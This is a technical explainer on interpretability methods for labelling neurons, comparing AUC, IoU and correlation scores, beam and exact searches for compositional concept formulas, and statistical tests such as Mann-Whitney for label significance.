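The drop in AUC is 0.026 for a concept in 10% of images and 0.00025 for one in 0.1% of images, the share of one ImageNet class. With extra labels, half the positives are inactive images that rank no higher than the negatives, so the AUC falls to 0.75 however rare the concept is.

Correlation avoids the problem through the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without it, correlation would rank a given neuron's labels by the mean activation difference alone, which detects missing labels in only 59.81% of cases. Halving the number of labels for a rare concept hardly changes the two averages but shrinks the factor by about 29%, so the correlation also falls.

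A method that picks the highest score can, in principle, use a fall as small as 0.00025. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on the output neurons of a vision transformer by counting any fall above 0.0001 as a detection. The detection rate for INVERT's AUC rose from 21% to 78%, which is still short of the pass mark. Differences this small are also easily lost in the random variation between sets of images.

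The average of 52.81% covers a wide range of results. INVERT's AUC detected missing labels in every case for the bird attributes, which each appeared in at least 5% of the images. On those detectors, it also did slightly better than correlation in one of the two evaluations with known concepts, scoring 0.896 against 0.888. AUC's weakness is therefore specific to rare concepts, which make up most of ImageNet's candidate labels.

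The results for IoU also need some caution. The true concepts of hidden neurons are unknown, so the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct. Spoiling that label is almost bound to lower the IoU, so IoU's perfect detection rate on the hidden neurons of a ResNet-50 is weak evidence in its favour. Correlation also detected every spoiled label there, without this advantage. In the evaluation with known concepts, the researchers tuned thresholds on 5% of the neurons using their correct labels, which isn't possible for a hidden layer. They also warn that passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good score, and that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

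The evaluation with known concepts is also harder than labelling, because it pools all pairs. A score does badly if its values aren't comparable between neurons, even if it picks the right label for each. Bykov and colleagues tested labelling alone on the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers. INVERT chose the correct class for 73.2%, 82.2% and 86.9% of them, while Network Dissection chose it for about 19% in each network. But Network Dissection had to use masks made from rough boxes around objects, and these neurons output a single number instead of a map. The comparison therefore shows the disadvantage of depending on masks more than any weakness in IoU. When Oikarinen and colleagues used whole-image labels, IoU scored a nearly perfect 0.999 on the output neurons of a vision transformer, and INVERT's AUC scored 0.94.

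### The case for AUC

AUC has advantages that these tests don't measure. It can be read directly as a probability, and its chance value is 0.5 for every concept, whereas the chance value of IoU depends on the sizes of the concept and the active region. When Bykov and colleagues gave randomly chosen wrong labels to the output neurons of two networks, the average AUCs were 0.5005 and 0.5001, while the average IoUs were 0.0077 and 0.0007. AUC also doesn't need masks or a threshold, and it is a rescaled version of the statistic in an exact significance test. It is biased toward narrow labels, but a minimum concept fraction can limit this by excluding candidates that are true of too few images.

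For these reasons AUC remains in use, especially for screening large numbers of features. *VFUSE* (2026) computed it for each of 12,288 sparse autoencoder features to find those associated with virulence in proteins. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked possible reasoning features by AUC, and required an AUC of at least 0.6, statistical significance and a minimum difference in activation. In one Gemma model, 95% of the 100 highest-ranked features depended on particular tokens. A screen like this can find features that separate two sets of texts, but further tests are needed to learn which difference between the texts a feature responds to.

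AUPRC is often recommended in place of AUC when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that it is not generally better than AUC for comparing models on such data, and show that it can unduly favour improvements for subgroups in which positives are more common. Their argument concerns several models on one task, whereas labelling compares several concepts for one neuron, so it does not overturn the results of the two label tests. But labelling has a related problem, which is that broad labels start with an advantage. When the neuron predicts the concept, the chance value of AUPRC is the concept fraction, so a neuron that responds at random would get about 0.001 for one dog breed and 0.118 for all dogs.

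The choice between AUC and IoU has large effects. Bykov and colleagues labelled the neurons of a scene classifier once with each score, using the same annotated images. In the classifier's last convolutional layer, labels chosen by AUC had an average AUC of 0.90 and an average IoU of 0.006, while those chosen by IoU averaged 0.84 and 0.058. In the layer before, labels chosen by IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. Even among concepts with some overlap, the two scores correlated only weakly, at 0.21 to 0.34 depending on the layer.

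They take this as evidence against IoU. For one neuron, IoU selected "car" and AUC selected "ocean". "Ocean" had an IoU of zero, yet some of the neuron's most activating images were of the ocean. This can happen because the AUC used each image's average activation, which can be high even if no position inside the concept's mask exceeds the threshold. The example shows that IoU can miss a real association. But a match with the most activating images doesn't show that other ocean pictures activate the neuron, or that "ocean" covers everything it responds to, so "ocean" may still be a poor description.

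### Matching the score to the purpose

AUC is a reasonable way to choose among candidates that are about equally common, such as the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 50 images each, because none of them gains an advantage from being rarer. If the list mixes single classes with broad categories, correlation is safer, as is AUC with a minimum concept fraction. IoU with masks is suited to finding *where* in an image a neuron responds, since whole-image labels don't record location.

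An audit usually needs precision and recall reported separately, because a single combined score would not show which is low. A doctor who relies on a "lung opacity" neuron needs to know its precision, the fraction of X-rays activating it that show opacity. Someone who wants to remove a model's response to watermarks by deleting one neuron needs to know its recall, the fraction of watermarked images that activate it.

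Cost also affects the choice of score when people supply the concept labels. Precision only requires them to check the active images, so most human studies have measured only precision. Correlation requires a label for every image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that evaluating one label for one neuron this way costs about $600 with three raters per image. Their raters also made errors on about 13% of images. At that rate, a single rater checking the ImageNet validation set for a concept with 50 true examples would wrongly mark about 6,500 images. The researchers cut the cost to $0.72 by choosing the most informative images and weighing the raters' answers against a model's estimates.

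A label should be tested with a different score from the one used to choose it. A label chosen for its high AUC has a high AUC almost by construction, so a high correlation or precision is further evidence that it fits. The same study tested several labelling methods this way, scoring all their labels with correlation. In the first round, which used concept labels from an image-text model, INVERT's single-concept labels had an average correlation of 0.19 for a layer of ResNet-50 and 0.13 for a layer of a vision transformer. Another method, which fits concepts to the full range of a neuron's activations, averaged 0.18 and 0.27 for the same layers when it also used the dataset's class labels and was limited to one concept. INVERT's labels, which were chosen by AUC, therefore scored about as high as the other method's in ResNet-50 and about half as high in the vision transformer.

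Human raters then checked labels from five methods on 100 neurons in each network. INVERT's labels had an average correlation of 0.12. The best method was a version of the full-range method that took its concept labels from the image-text model, and its labels averaged 0.19. Using that model to help combine the raters' answers might have biased the results towards this method, but the method still came first in both networks when the researchers combined the answers without the model's estimates. All these correlations are low, so even the best single-concept labels left most of the variation in the neurons' activations unexplained.

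A second score doesn't replace held-out images, because a label that fits one set of images partly by luck will tend to do well on other scores for that set too. With the split described earlier, one could choose a label by AUC on the first half of the ImageNet validation set, then report its correlation, precision and recall on the second half.

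## Searching for combinations of concepts

A single concept describes a neuron well only if it covers everything the neuron responds to. Mu and Andreas found three kinds of neuron that don't meet this condition. Of the neurons in their scene classifier whose formulas they judged meaningful, 57% responded to a family of related things, such as several kinds of bathroom. Another 32% responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. The formula for one of these was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the researchers concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails, which nobody had annotated. The rest responded to part of a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

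The same happens in language models. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some of its neurons were active when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not, a pattern that no single word can express.

A *compositional concept* is a formula that joins basic concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For each image, the formula turns the ones and zeros of the basic concepts into a single one or zero:

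$$\text{NOT } c = 1 - c, \qquad c_1 \text{ AND } c_2 = \min(c_1, c_2), \qquad c_1 \text{ OR } c_2 = \max(c_1, c_2)$$

The result is another column of ones and zeros, so AUC, IoU and the other scores still work on it. The formula length $L$ is the number of basic concepts in the formula, so "dog OR llama" has length 2. OR makes a label broader and AND makes it narrower. ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't overlap, so no image fits "beagle AND pug". AND becomes useful with negations and broader categories, as in "dog AND NOT beagle".

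### Why nobody tries every formula

INVERT's list for ImageNet has $k$ = 1,473 concepts, or $2k$ = 2,946 with their negations. If formulas grow from left to right, each added concept can be any of the 2,946, joined by AND or OR. The number of formulas of length $L$ is therefore

$$2k\,(4k)^{L-1}$$

This gives 17 million formulas at length 2, 102 billion at length 3 and about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ at length 5. Many are repeats, since "dog OR cat" is the same as "cat OR dog", but removing them would still leave far too many to score. Scoring every formula of length 3 for one neuron would take more than three years at a thousandth of a second each.

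### Beam search by hand

Bykov and colleagues adapted the shortcut that Mu and Andreas had used, a *beam search*, which extends only the most promising formulas. It has two settings, the beam size $B$ and the final length $L$:

1. Score all $2k$ basic concepts and negations, and keep the best $B$.
2. Join each of these $B$ formulas with every basic concept and negation, once by AND and once by OR. This makes $4Bk$ new formulas.
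3. Score the new formulas and keep the best $B$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas have length $L$, then return the one with the highest AUC.

With $B$ = 3 and $L$ = 3, INVERT scores 38,298 formulas for each neuron, about one in 2.7 million of those that exist.

The eight images used earlier to calculate AUC can serve as an example, with two more concepts added.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
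|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $B$ be 2 and $L$ be 3. In the first round, the search scores three concepts and three negations. "Dog" has an AUC of 0.80, "indoors" 0.75 and "cat" 0.58, and the negations all score below 0.5. The search keeps "dog" and "indoors".

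The second round makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 formulas, some of which are duplicates or match nothing. The best are "dog AND indoors" at 0.92, "dog OR cat" at 0.87 and "cat AND indoors" at 0.86. The search keeps the first two.

The third round extends both. Adding "AND indoors" to "dog OR cat" gives "(dog OR cat) AND indoors", which is true of images 1, 2 and 3. The neuron responds more strongly to these three images of indoor pets than to any others, so the AUC is 1.

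With a beam size of 1, the search would have missed this formula. It would have kept only "dog AND indoors" after the second round, and adding "OR cat" would include the outdoor cat in image 6, which lowers the AUC to 0.88. The search can't go back and replace AND with OR, so it would have finished with an AUC of 0.92.

### Setting how broad a label may be

INVERT can also restrict the concept fraction $T$, the share of images for which a formula is true. At each round, the search keeps only formulas that satisfy

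$$\alpha \le T(\varphi) \le \beta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < \beta \le 0.5$$

By default $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The upper limit prevents labels such as "NOT beagle", which is true of 99.9% of ImageNet. Because the limits apply at every round, the search can also miss an allowed formula by rejecting a shorter one needed to build it. In the example, "dog OR cat" is true of five images out of eight, so with $\beta$ = 0.5 the search drops it and keeps "cat AND indoors". It then ends at "(cat AND indoors) OR dog", with an AUC of 0.94, and misses the perfect formula, which is within the limit because it is true of only three images.

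The lower limit matters more in practice, because without it AUC tends to select a single class. If a neuron has an AUC of 0.97 for one ImageNet class and 0.93 for another, its AUC for the two joined by OR is close to their average, 0.95. Each class no longer counts among the other's negatives, but with 50 images per class this can add at most 0.001 to the average. Joining classes with OR therefore almost never beats the best single class by a noticeable margin, even if the neuron responds strongly to both.

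Bykov and colleagues labelled 50 random neurons in each of four ImageNet models, with formula lengths from 1 to 5 and minimum fractions from 0 to 1%. The highest AUCs generally came from single classes with no minimum. Once they set a minimum, longer formulas scored better than shorter ones. A formula of length 1 has to use a whole WordNet category, whereas a longer one can combine smaller groups or exclude members that don't fit.

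They call the result a trade-off between simplicity and precision, and illustrate it with neuron 88 in a late layer of ResNet18. The neuron's three labels below all have length 3. The last column, calculated from the AUC, gives the average number of images without the concept that rank above an image with it.

| Formula | Concept fraction | AUC | Images without the concept ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
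| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.9601 | about 2,000 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.9234 | about 3,800 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.8233 | about 8,700 |

The second formula came from a minimum fraction of 0.5% and the third from 1%. The first covers three ImageNet classes, the second seven and the third sixteen. All three suggest that the neuron responds to large vehicles, but not all of them include buses and other public transport. The falling AUC suggests that the neuron responds much less to some of the classes in the third formula. However, because AUC favours narrow labels, even a neuron that responded to all sixteen classes could get the first formula. The average activation for each class would help to settle this. The choice of $\alpha$ partly determines the label, so researchers should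 fix it before seeing the labels and report it with them.

### Two scores, two sets of formulas

Bykov and colleagues also compared longer formulas chosen by AUC with those chosen by IoU, using two scene classifiers and images from the ADE20K dataset. The table gives averages over all neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet18 and in the final feature layer of DenseNet161.

| Network | Length | AUC, if chosen by AUC | IoU, if chosen by AUC | AUC, if chosen by IoU | IoU, if chosen by IoU |
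|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1 | 0.896 | 0.006 | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| ResNet18 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.831 | 0.076 |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.818 | 0.085 |
| DenseNet161 | 1 | 0.893 | 0.002 | 0.745 | 0.036 |
| DenseNet161 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.725 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet161 | 3 | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0.713 | 0.050 |

Longer formulas improve only the score that the search maximises. When the search maximises IoU, longer formulas have a higher IoU but a slightly lower AUC. When it maximises AUC, the AUC becomes almost perfect at length 2, while the IoU stays near zero.

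The average AUC reached 0.997 with just two concepts, probably because the search had no minimum concept fraction and so, for many neurons, chose a formula that picks out only a few top images. Unlike ImageNet classes, the 1,105 concepts in ADE20K overlap, since one image can contain a lamp, a sofa and the colour red, so there are about 610,000 pairs to join by AND. Many pairs occur together in only one or two images, and a formula that is true only of the neuron's most activating image has an AUC of exactly 1. The very low IoUs fit this explanation but don't prove it, because IoU also penalises a label for covering a different part of the image. The concept fractions would show how many images each formula covers, so any report of a high AUC for a formula should include them.

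### Finding the best formula with certainty

A beam search can miss the best formula, as the pet example showed, and its output doesn't show whether it has. To measure how often this happens, La Rosa and Gilpin used their exact search for the formula with the highest IoU, published in 2025 and revised in May 2026. It covers formulas that add concepts one at a time, without repeating any, and join them by OR, AND or AND NOT. It excludes formulas that join two compound parts, such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".

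For a list of $k$ concepts and a maximum length of 3, the number of formulas of this form is

$$k + 3k(k-1) + 9k(k-1)(k-2)$$

Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection, has 1,198 concepts in the version they used, which gives about 15 billion formulas. Scoring each in 0.005 seconds would take about 21,000 hours per neuron. (The paper's own estimate is 400 million hours, which doesn't follow from its formula count.)

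The exact search avoids most of this work by calculating the highest score that a partial formula could still reach. To do so, it sorts pixels into two kinds. *Unique* pixels have exactly one concept, and *common* pixels have several. For any formula,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|I^U| + |I^C|}{|N| + |E^U| + |E^C|}$$

where $N$ is the set of pixels on which the neuron is active, $I$ is the part of the formula's area inside $N$, and $E$ is the part outside it. The superscripts $U$ and $C$ stand for unique and common pixels.

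The split helps because each operator's effect on unique pixels is easy to calculate. OR keeps the unique pixels of both sides, and AND NOT keeps those of the left side. AND removes them all, because no unique pixel can have two concepts. Only the result for the common pixels is uncertain, because it depends on which ones the two sides share. For these, the algorithm calculates the largest and smallest possible counts from the totals for each concept, without comparing the masks.

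La Rosa and Gilpin illustrate the split with six pixels and three concepts.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| $c_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| $c_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| $c_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

Pixels 3 and 4 are unique and the other four are common. The same pixels show how a beam search can miss the best formula. The best formula of length 2 is "$c_1$ AND $c_2$", with an IoU of 2/3. The best of length 3 is "($c_3$ AND NOT $c_1$) OR $c_2$", with an IoU of 3/4. But its first part, "$c_3$ AND NOT $c_1$", covers only pixel 3 and has an IoU of 1/3, so a beam search that keeps three formulas drops it and ends with an IoU of 2/3.

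The exact search would keep it. A third concept could add up to two active pixels without adding any inactive ones, so the IoU could reach 3/3. "$c_1$ AND NOT $c_2$" covers only pixels 5 and 6, where the neuron is inactive. Even if a third concept joined by OR covered all three active pixels, pixels 5 and 6 would remain, so the IoU would be at most 3/5. Joining by AND or AND NOT can't add any active pixels. Since "$c_1$ AND $c_2$" already has an IoU of 2/3, the search can discard "$c_1$ AND NOT $c_2$" and everything built from it without scoring any of them.

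On real data, the algorithm keeps a queue of partial formulas and always takes the one with the highest possible score. It first uses a rough upper limit on the score, based on totals for the whole dataset, then a tighter one calculated image by image. If the formula still looks promising, the algorithm extends it with every concept, or calculates its actual IoU if it is complete. When a formula is guaranteed to reach a certain score, the algorithm deletes everything in the queue that can't match it. The limits never underestimate what a partial formula can reach, so when the queue is empty, the algorithm has found the best possible formula.

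La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 random units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier. They used the top 0.5% of activations, a maximum formula length of 3 and, for the beam searches, a beam size of 5. The table gives the average seconds per unit. The guided beam search uses their estimates to skip calculating the IoU of formulas that can't enter the beam, and it returns the same labels as the plain version.

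| Dataset | Concepts | Overlap between concepts | Exact search | Plain beam search | Guided beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | none | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| ADE20K, extended | 847 | none | 91 | 450 | 12 |
| Broden | 1,198 | frequent | 5,768 | 5,929 | 123 |

Although complete, the exact search can be as fast as the partial beam search because it compares pixel masks for far fewer formulas. On Broden, it does this for an average of 47 formulas per unit, compared with nearly 54,000 for the plain beam search, although it also makes over 100 million quick estimates. Even so, 5,768 seconds per unit is about 1.6 hours, or 34 days for all 512 units of the layer on one graphics card. For two other networks, AlexNet and DenseNet161, the exact search took somewhat longer than the plain beam search on Broden.

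With Broden's overlapping concepts, the beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. The best formulas scored only slightly higher on those units, raising the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet161.

But two formulas with similar scores can be worded very differently. In at least 73% of these cases, the beam search's formula and the best one used different concepts. For unit 30 of ResNet18, the beam search returned "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.088. The best formula was "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. The beam search can't have kept "table AND dining room" at length 2, because it would then have tried adding "OR balcony interior" and found the better formula.

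In other cases the concepts and the score were the same, and only the way the concepts were combined differed. The beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The formulas give different results only for a ball pit in a dining room, which no image in the dataset shows. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because it doesn't exclude a case that the data never tested. That rule is sensible, but it isn't based on the IoU, which is the same for both formulas.

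For most purposes, a guided beam search with a wide beam is enough. On the extended ADE20K, increasing the beam size from 5 to 20 raised the time per unit only from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes. The exact search is worth the extra time for the few units on which a conclusion depends. It is slowest for units with no clear match, where many formulas score about equally, and La Rosa and Gilpin suggest leaving those to the beam search. They derived their limits for IoU, so their results don't show how often INVERT's search fails to find the formula with the highest AUC.

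### A separate formula for each range of activations

All the IoU results so far describe only a neuron's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead produce clustered explanations, which give a separate formula for each of five activation ranges. They set the boundaries with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar values, and chose five ranges because adding more mostly repeated the same labels with lower scores.

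A plain beam search took over an hour per neuron on their machine, which was too slow for five searches per neuron. They made it faster by estimating each formula's best possible IoU from the size and position of its concepts' outlines. The search then had to calculate the actual IoU of 129 formulas per neuron on average, instead of 39,656, and finished in under two minutes. It returns the same formula as the plain beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin kept the same settings in their later work on open vocabularies: formulas of up to three concepts, a beam size of 5 and five ranges.

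For some neurons in a ResNet18 scene classifier, the five formulas are related. Neuron 455 responds to streets in every activation range, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. For other neurons the formulas are unrelated. The labels for neuron 368 include "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues read the formulas of 128 random neurons and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated things somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the strongest activations. Both figures depend on personal judgement, and reading five formulas gives more chances to find something unrelated than reading one.

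The weakest activations produced the highest average IoU (0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest) but the least informative labels. In the lowest range, 93% of the neurons had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which are true of parts of nearly every image. The researchers call these default labels because the same kind appeared in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks. The high IoU comes largely from chance overlap, since weak activations and common colours both cover large areas. If each covered half of all pixels and they were unrelated, the expected IoU would be about 0.33. IoUs from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and an average over the five ranges mostly reflects the weak ones.

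### A better score is not a truer label

Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best available score, because the search can still choose any short formula. La Rosa and colleagues therefore warn that length can raise IoU artificially, and they compared single concepts with formulas of up to three concepts on several other measures. The average IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of the neuron's active area that the label covers barely changed, from 0.14 to 0.15. Another measure compares the neuron's activations on the full image with its activations when the network is given only the labelled regions. The two should be similar if the label captures what activates the neuron, but their similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.57. The results varied widely between neurons, so this fall may not be meaningful, but these measures give little evidence that the longer labels were better descriptions.

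Finding the true optimum doesn't solve this problem. For unit 39 of ResNet18, La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.044, and the exact search returned "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", with 0.047. For unit 41, the beam search returned "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", with 0.0687, and the exact search returned "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with 0.0691. Both of the exact search's formulas fit the annotated pixels slightly better, but a difference of 0.0004 is too small to conclude that unit 41 responds to pink mountains and not to meat, because slightly different images could easily reverse the order.

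A missing concept is as much of a problem for formulas as for single labels. The formula for the vertical-rails neuron gives the wrong prediction for a picture of a railing with no cradle, bus or fire escape. When a formula joins unrelated things, researchers should therefore check whether the images have something else in common before concluding that the neuron responds to several things.

Descriptions that fit the examples behind them often fail on new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, had a language model write rules for sparse autoencoder features from the tokens that activate them. It produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% passed a test on new tokens. To pass, a rule had to average at least 75% accuracy across tokens that activate the feature and tokens that don't. The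 failure rate could be quite different for formulas found by search, but a search over billions of formulas has at least as much freedom to find one that fits its examples by luck.

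## Testing a concept that was fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron responds to dogs and writes down the label "dog" before looking at any activations. Because there is only one neuron and one concept, a standard test can show how easily chance could have produced the AUC. The null hypothesis is that the activations have the same distribution on images with dogs as on images without them. A label chosen by a search needs a different test.

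### From AUC to a p-value

In the earlier example with eight images, three contained dogs and the AUC was 0.80. There are 56 ways to choose three images from eight, and under the null hypothesis each is equally likely to be the set with dogs. Seven of the 56 sets give an AUC of 0.80 or more, so the p-value is 7/56, or 0.125. Even a perfect AUC of 1 would have a p-value of 1/56, or about 0.018.

This calculation is the Mann-Whitney U test, also called the Wilcoxon test. Its statistic, $U$, is the number of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation, so

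$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{U}{N_1 N_0}$$

where $N_1$ images have the concept and $N_0$ lack it. There is a quicker way to get $U$ than comparing every pair. Rank all the activations from 1 for the lowest upwards, add the ranks of the images with the concept, and subtract the smallest total they could have, $N_1(N_1+1)/2$. The three dogs have ranks 8, 6 and 4, which add up to 18. Subtracting 6 leaves 12, the number of correct pairs counted earlier.

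Nobody can list every possible set for 50,000 images, but it isn't necessary. Under the null hypothesis, the ranks of the images with the concept are a random draw from the numbers 1 to $N_1 + N_0$. The average AUC is then 0.5, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_1 + N_0 + 1}{12\,N_1 N_0}}$$

When both groups are reasonably large, the AUC roughly follows a normal distribution, so the p-value can be calculated from $z$, the AUC's distance from 0.5 in standard deviations. The documentation for SciPy, a widely used Python library, sets the minimum at just over 20 examples per group.

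A single ImageNet class has 50 positives and 49,950 negatives, so $\sigma_0$ is 0.041. An AUC of 0.60 is 0.10 above chance, which makes $z$ about 2.4. The *two-sided* p-value is about 0.014. It counts results at least this far from 0.5 in either direction, so an AUC of 0.40 would have the same p-value. A *one-sided* test counts only high AUCs, so its p-value is half as large, 0.007.

A researcher who chooses a label for its high AUC is claiming that the neuron is more active when the concept is present, so the one-sided test fits. The two-sided test is right if the researcher would also have reported a neuron that is less active for dogs. The researcher has to choose the test before seeing the data, because switching to the one-sided test after seeing the result halves the p-value without any new evidence. Bykov and colleagues used the stricter two-sided test for INVERT.

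### A tiny p-value for a weak match

When a concept is rare, $\sigma_0$ is close to $1/\sqrt{12 N_1}$, so it depends almost entirely on the number of positives. The table shows the effect for a dataset of 50,000 images. The third column gives the approximate AUC at which a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.05.

| Images with the concept | Standard deviation under the null | Smallest significant AUC | $z$ for an AUC of 0.60 |
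|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.580 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.525 | 7.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.0043 | 0.508 | 23 |

With 5,000 positives and 45,000 negatives, an AUC of 0.508 is statistically significant, but the effect is too small to call the neuron a detector. About 22,100 of the negatives outrank a typical positive, compared with 22,500 by chance.

Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, showed the same problem by simulation. He drew two groups of 1,000 numbers from skewed distributions with equal means and equal medians, but with standard deviations that differed by 10%. The probability that a number from one group was below a number from the other was 56%, and the test was significant in 99% of the simulated studies. Fagerland recommends comparing means with a t-test in large studies, but that advice matters less here because a researcher who uses AUC wants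 to know how often one group outranks the other. Even with a very small p-value, though, an AUC of 0.56 is still a weak match.

P-values can rank labels in the opposite order from AUC. The three formulas for neuron 88 of ResNet18, with AUCs of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.82, are true of 150, 350 and 800 images. If someone had fixed these formulas in advance, their AUCs would lie about 19, 27 and 31 standard deviations above chance. The formula with the lowest AUC would have the strongest evidence against the null hypothesis because it covers the most images.

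A *confidence interval* for the AUC shows both the size of the match and its uncertainty. It needs a different standard deviation, because $\sigma_0$ assumes that the neuron and the concept are unrelated. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give the standard error for any AUC, written here as $A$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (N_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (N_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{N_1 N_0}}$$

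$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outrank a random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. Both can be estimated from the data. Under the null hypothesis, $A$ is 1/2, both $Q$s are 1/3, and the formula reduces to $\sigma_0$.

In Hanley and McNeil's example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. The AUC was 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.96. For the neuron with 50 positives and an AUC of 0.60, the interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.68. With 5,000 positives and an AUC of 0.51, it is roughly 0.50 to 0.52, which shows that the match is real but negligible. A researcher can also set a stricter standard than chance, such as requiring the whole interval to lie above 0.8.

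### INVERT's test, and why IoU has no equivalent

Bykov and colleagues illustrate the test with neuron 592 of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. A poor label for this neuron had a p-value of 0.35, while its INVERT labels all had p-values below 0.005. The INVERT labels came from several settings of the minimum concept fraction, so they cover different numbers of images.

The test correctly fails to distinguish the poor label from chance. For a class with 50 images, a p-value of 0.35 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54 or 0.46, well within the range of chance. The result for the chosen labels is less informative, because a low p-value doesn't require a high AUC. An AUC of 0.615 is enough for a p-value of 0.005 with 50 images, and 0.536 is enough with 500. Papers therefore have to report the AUC alongside the p-value.

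IoU has no standard formula like $\sigma_0$. Under the null hypothesis, the distribution of AUC depends only on the number of positives and negatives, apart from ties. The distribution of a pixel-based IoU depends on the sizes of the concept and the active region and on how both are arranged within the images. A few large patches can overlap a great deal by chance, whereas the overlap between thousands of scattered pixels is more predictable. The cut-off of 0.04 in Network Dissection therefore doesn't correspond to any particular p-value.

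The exception is IoU computed on whole images, each counted as active or inactive. If the numbers of active images and concept images are fixed, IoU depends only on how many images belong to both groups, and the probability of each overlap can be found by counting. This calculation gave the p-value of 1/20 for "pet" in the six animal pictures.

### Features that are mostly zero

The formula for $\sigma_0$ assumes that no two activations are equal. Ties are common in sparse autoencoder features and in networks that use ReLU, which replaces every negative activation with zero, so the test needs the version of AUC that counts a tie as half a correct pair. Under INVERT's published formula, which gives ties no credit, an unrelated feature that is zero on 99% of images would have an average AUC of about 0.01, and comparing that AUC with 0.5 would be meaningless.

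Ties also shrink the standard deviation, since every tied pair contributes exactly one half. The correction is to multiply $\sigma_0$ by

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_k (t_k^3 - t_k)}{N^3 - N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $t_k$ is the size of each group of equal values. If the only ties are zeros, and they make up a share $s$ of the examples, the factor is close to $\sqrt{1-s^3}$. It is 0.94 when half the activations are zero, which hardly matters, but 0.17 when 99% are.

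A feature that is active on 5 of the 50 images with a concept and on 1% of the others has an AUC of only about 0.545, because most pairs are ties. Correcting for ties raises $z$ from 1.1, which looks like chance, to 6.4, which gives a p-value of less than one in a billion.

That second figure is also wrong. The feature is active on about 505 images, and the probability that five or more of them fall among the 50 by chance is about 0.00015. The association is real, but the normal approximation exaggerates the evidence for it by a factor of nearly a million, because chance alone would put only half an active image in the group on average. The correction for ties in standard software doesn't fix this. For very sparse features, counting the possibilities directly or shuffling the labels many times is safer.

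### Same distribution, or an AUC of 0.5?

Two sets of activations can have different distributions and still give an AUC of 0.5. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two groups of 1,000 numbers, both centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 3. Over 10,000 repetitions the AUC averaged 0.50. A neuron could behave like this if it responded very strongly to some dogs and very weakly to others. Its activations would be related to dogs, but the test would be unlikely to detect the relationship, however many images the researcher collected.

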